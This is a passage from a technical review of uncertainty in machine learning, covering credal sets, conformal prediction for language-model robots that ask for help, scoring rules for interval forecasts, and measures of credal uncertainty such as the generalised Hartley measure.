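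Wang and Chau also prove a bound on the averaged prediction's error if each label set contains the true distribution. Seven votes in ten can easily overstate the true share of people who would say "cup", and the set would then exclude the true distribution. The imprecise Dirichlet model would leave a margin for this, with a lower limit of 7/12, or about 0.58. The bound does not show that the network's predicted sets contain the true distribution.

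### Conformal sets and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can produce a set of answers, such as {cup, mug}, that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. The members of a credal set are instead probability distributions. A credal set that gives "cup" and "mug" probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 each is very narrow, but a conformal set for the same object would probably include both answers.

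Allen Ren and colleagues used conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask a person for help, in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). A language model proposes several actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks if it contains more. They tested the method on simulated and real robots. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes how to build the sets when a task has several steps. For a 90% guarantee:

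1. Engineers collect 99 task scenarios and the correct actions for each.
2. For each scenario, they record the lowest confidence that the language model gave to a correct action at any step.
3. They take the tenth lowest of these 99 numbers as the threshold.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every action whose confidence reaches the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone says "Bring me the cup" in a room with two cups. If the model gives the red cup 0.50 and the blue cup 0.40, the robot asks which one to bring. If it gives the red cup 0.90 and the blue cup 0.05, the robot fetches the red one.

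The new scenario is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so the robot's sets contain the correct actions at every step with at least 90% probability. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses correctly at least that often. This guarantee is an average over scenarios like the 99, so the robot could still do badly on a rare kind of task. A robot that always kept every action would also meet the guarantee, but it would ask for help at every step, so the rate of requests for help matters as much as the success rate.

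Later work extends the method. *CoFineLLM* fine-tunes the language model itself for planning with conformal sets. Jun Wang, Guocheng He and Yiannis Kantaros applied such sets to teams of robots in 2024, and *CommCP* (2026) applies them to communication between robots. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses conformal sets to translate instructions into temporal logic, a formal language that can specify a robot's task.

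Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) object in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that conformal prediction mainly captures noise. This fairly describes the two-cups case, where the instruction is ambiguous and a question resolves it. But if the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, the set may contain only one action, a wrong one, and the robot will not ask. Hofman and colleagues cite work that combines the two approaches, using conformal prediction to build credal sets with a coverage guarantee.

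### Why no single score rewards honest intervals

The Brier score rewards honest reporting of precise probabilities. If you believe that a door is open with probability 0.5, reporting 0.5 gives you the lowest expected penalty, 0.25. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no equivalent score exists for probability intervals.

Suppose your actual belief about the probability that the door is open is the interval [0.4, 0.6], and the score extends the Brier score by giving a report of that interval the same penalty whether the door is open or closed.

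- If the penalty is 0.30, you would do better by reporting exactly 0.5, which costs 0.25 either way.
- If it is 0.20, someone who believes exactly 0.5 would do better by reporting your interval.
- If it is 0.25, the score does not distinguish the two reports.

Setting different penalties for an imprecise report in the two outcomes does not help. Either both penalties are at least as high as those for some precise report, or they are low enough to tempt someone with a precise belief to give the imprecise report instead.

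Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as discounted accuracy for classifiers that return a set of classes. It gives 1 divided by the number of classes in the set if the right one is included, and 0 otherwise, so {cup, mug} earns 0.5 for a cup. Guessing between the two at random would earn the same on average, so a classifier gains nothing by returning both when it is unsure. Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá proposed in 2012 to give a pair that contains the right class 0.65 or 0.80 instead. For a robot that can ask a person which of the two is right, a score of 0.80 implies that having to ask reduces the value of a success by a fifth.

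Manchingal's thesis proposes a score for credal sets that combines their distance from the true label with their imprecision, using a weight the user chooses. Changing the weight can change which model scores best. Reporting coverage and efficiency separately avoids choosing a weight, but measuring coverage requires the true distribution, and few datasets have 50 labels per image from which to estimate it. In 2025 Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet showed that a grader can reward forecasters for reporting their sets honestly by randomly choosing how to reduce each set to one forecast before scoring it. The theorem does not cover such randomised scores.

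Most experiments avoid the problem by testing only whether the uncertainty values are in a useful order. Halving the width of every interval would leave that order unchanged, so these tests cannot show whether the bounds are right. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a disputed test. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* cites an objection by Li and colleagues that a network's uncertainty concerns the label, not whether the image comes from a new source. A network that has seen only photographs could correctly be sure that a cartoon cup is a cup. Wang and Chau left out detection tests for this reason.

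### How uncertain is a credal set?

To rank inputs, a program has to reduce each credal set to one number. A common choice is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. For two classes, the probability intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0, 0.2] are equally wide, but this measure is 0.03 bits for the first and 0.72 for the second. It is 1 bit for both [0, 0.5] and [0, 1]. Chau and colleagues are wrong to write that the measure can fall when the set grows, since adding distributions to a set never lowers its highest entropy or raises its lowest.

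The generalised Hartley measure is a sum over all sets of classes, in which the logarithm of each set's size is multiplied by the set's mass, calculated from the lower probabilities. With two classes, it equals the width of the probability interval. It was the best credal measure in Wang and colleagues' detection tests, where the entropy difference usually came last. But computing it requires going through every set of classes, which is impossible with a hundred classes.

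In its simplest form, Chau and colleagues' own measure, maximum mean imprecision, is the largest gap between an event's upper and lower probabilities. For the three networks that disagreed about the cup, this is 0.4, the gap for "mug". An upper limit that is quick to compute is 1 minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities, which here is also 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty as half the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set. They criticise the earlier measure because different credal sets can share the same bounds, but they prove that in this simplest form their measure is half the earlier one, so both rank inputs identically. The new measure is faster to compute because a program only has to compare the ensemble's members in pairs. On 59 datasets with up to ten classes, it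 took an average of 0.004 seconds per test set, compared with 8.7 seconds for the Hartley measure, and did almost as well at selective prediction (86.8 against 87.1). One badly trained network can distort it, since it depends on the two most distant members.

For two classes, the method also splits the total uncertainty into noise and imprecision. If "open" has the interval [0.4, 0.7], the total is 0.6, of which 0.3 is noise that remains under every distribution in the set and 0.3 is imprecision, the width of the interval. In the same experiments, ranking inputs by noise gave better selective prediction than ranking them by imprecision (89.2 against 86.8). This is plausible for test data similar to the training data, where many mistakes come from classes that look alike.
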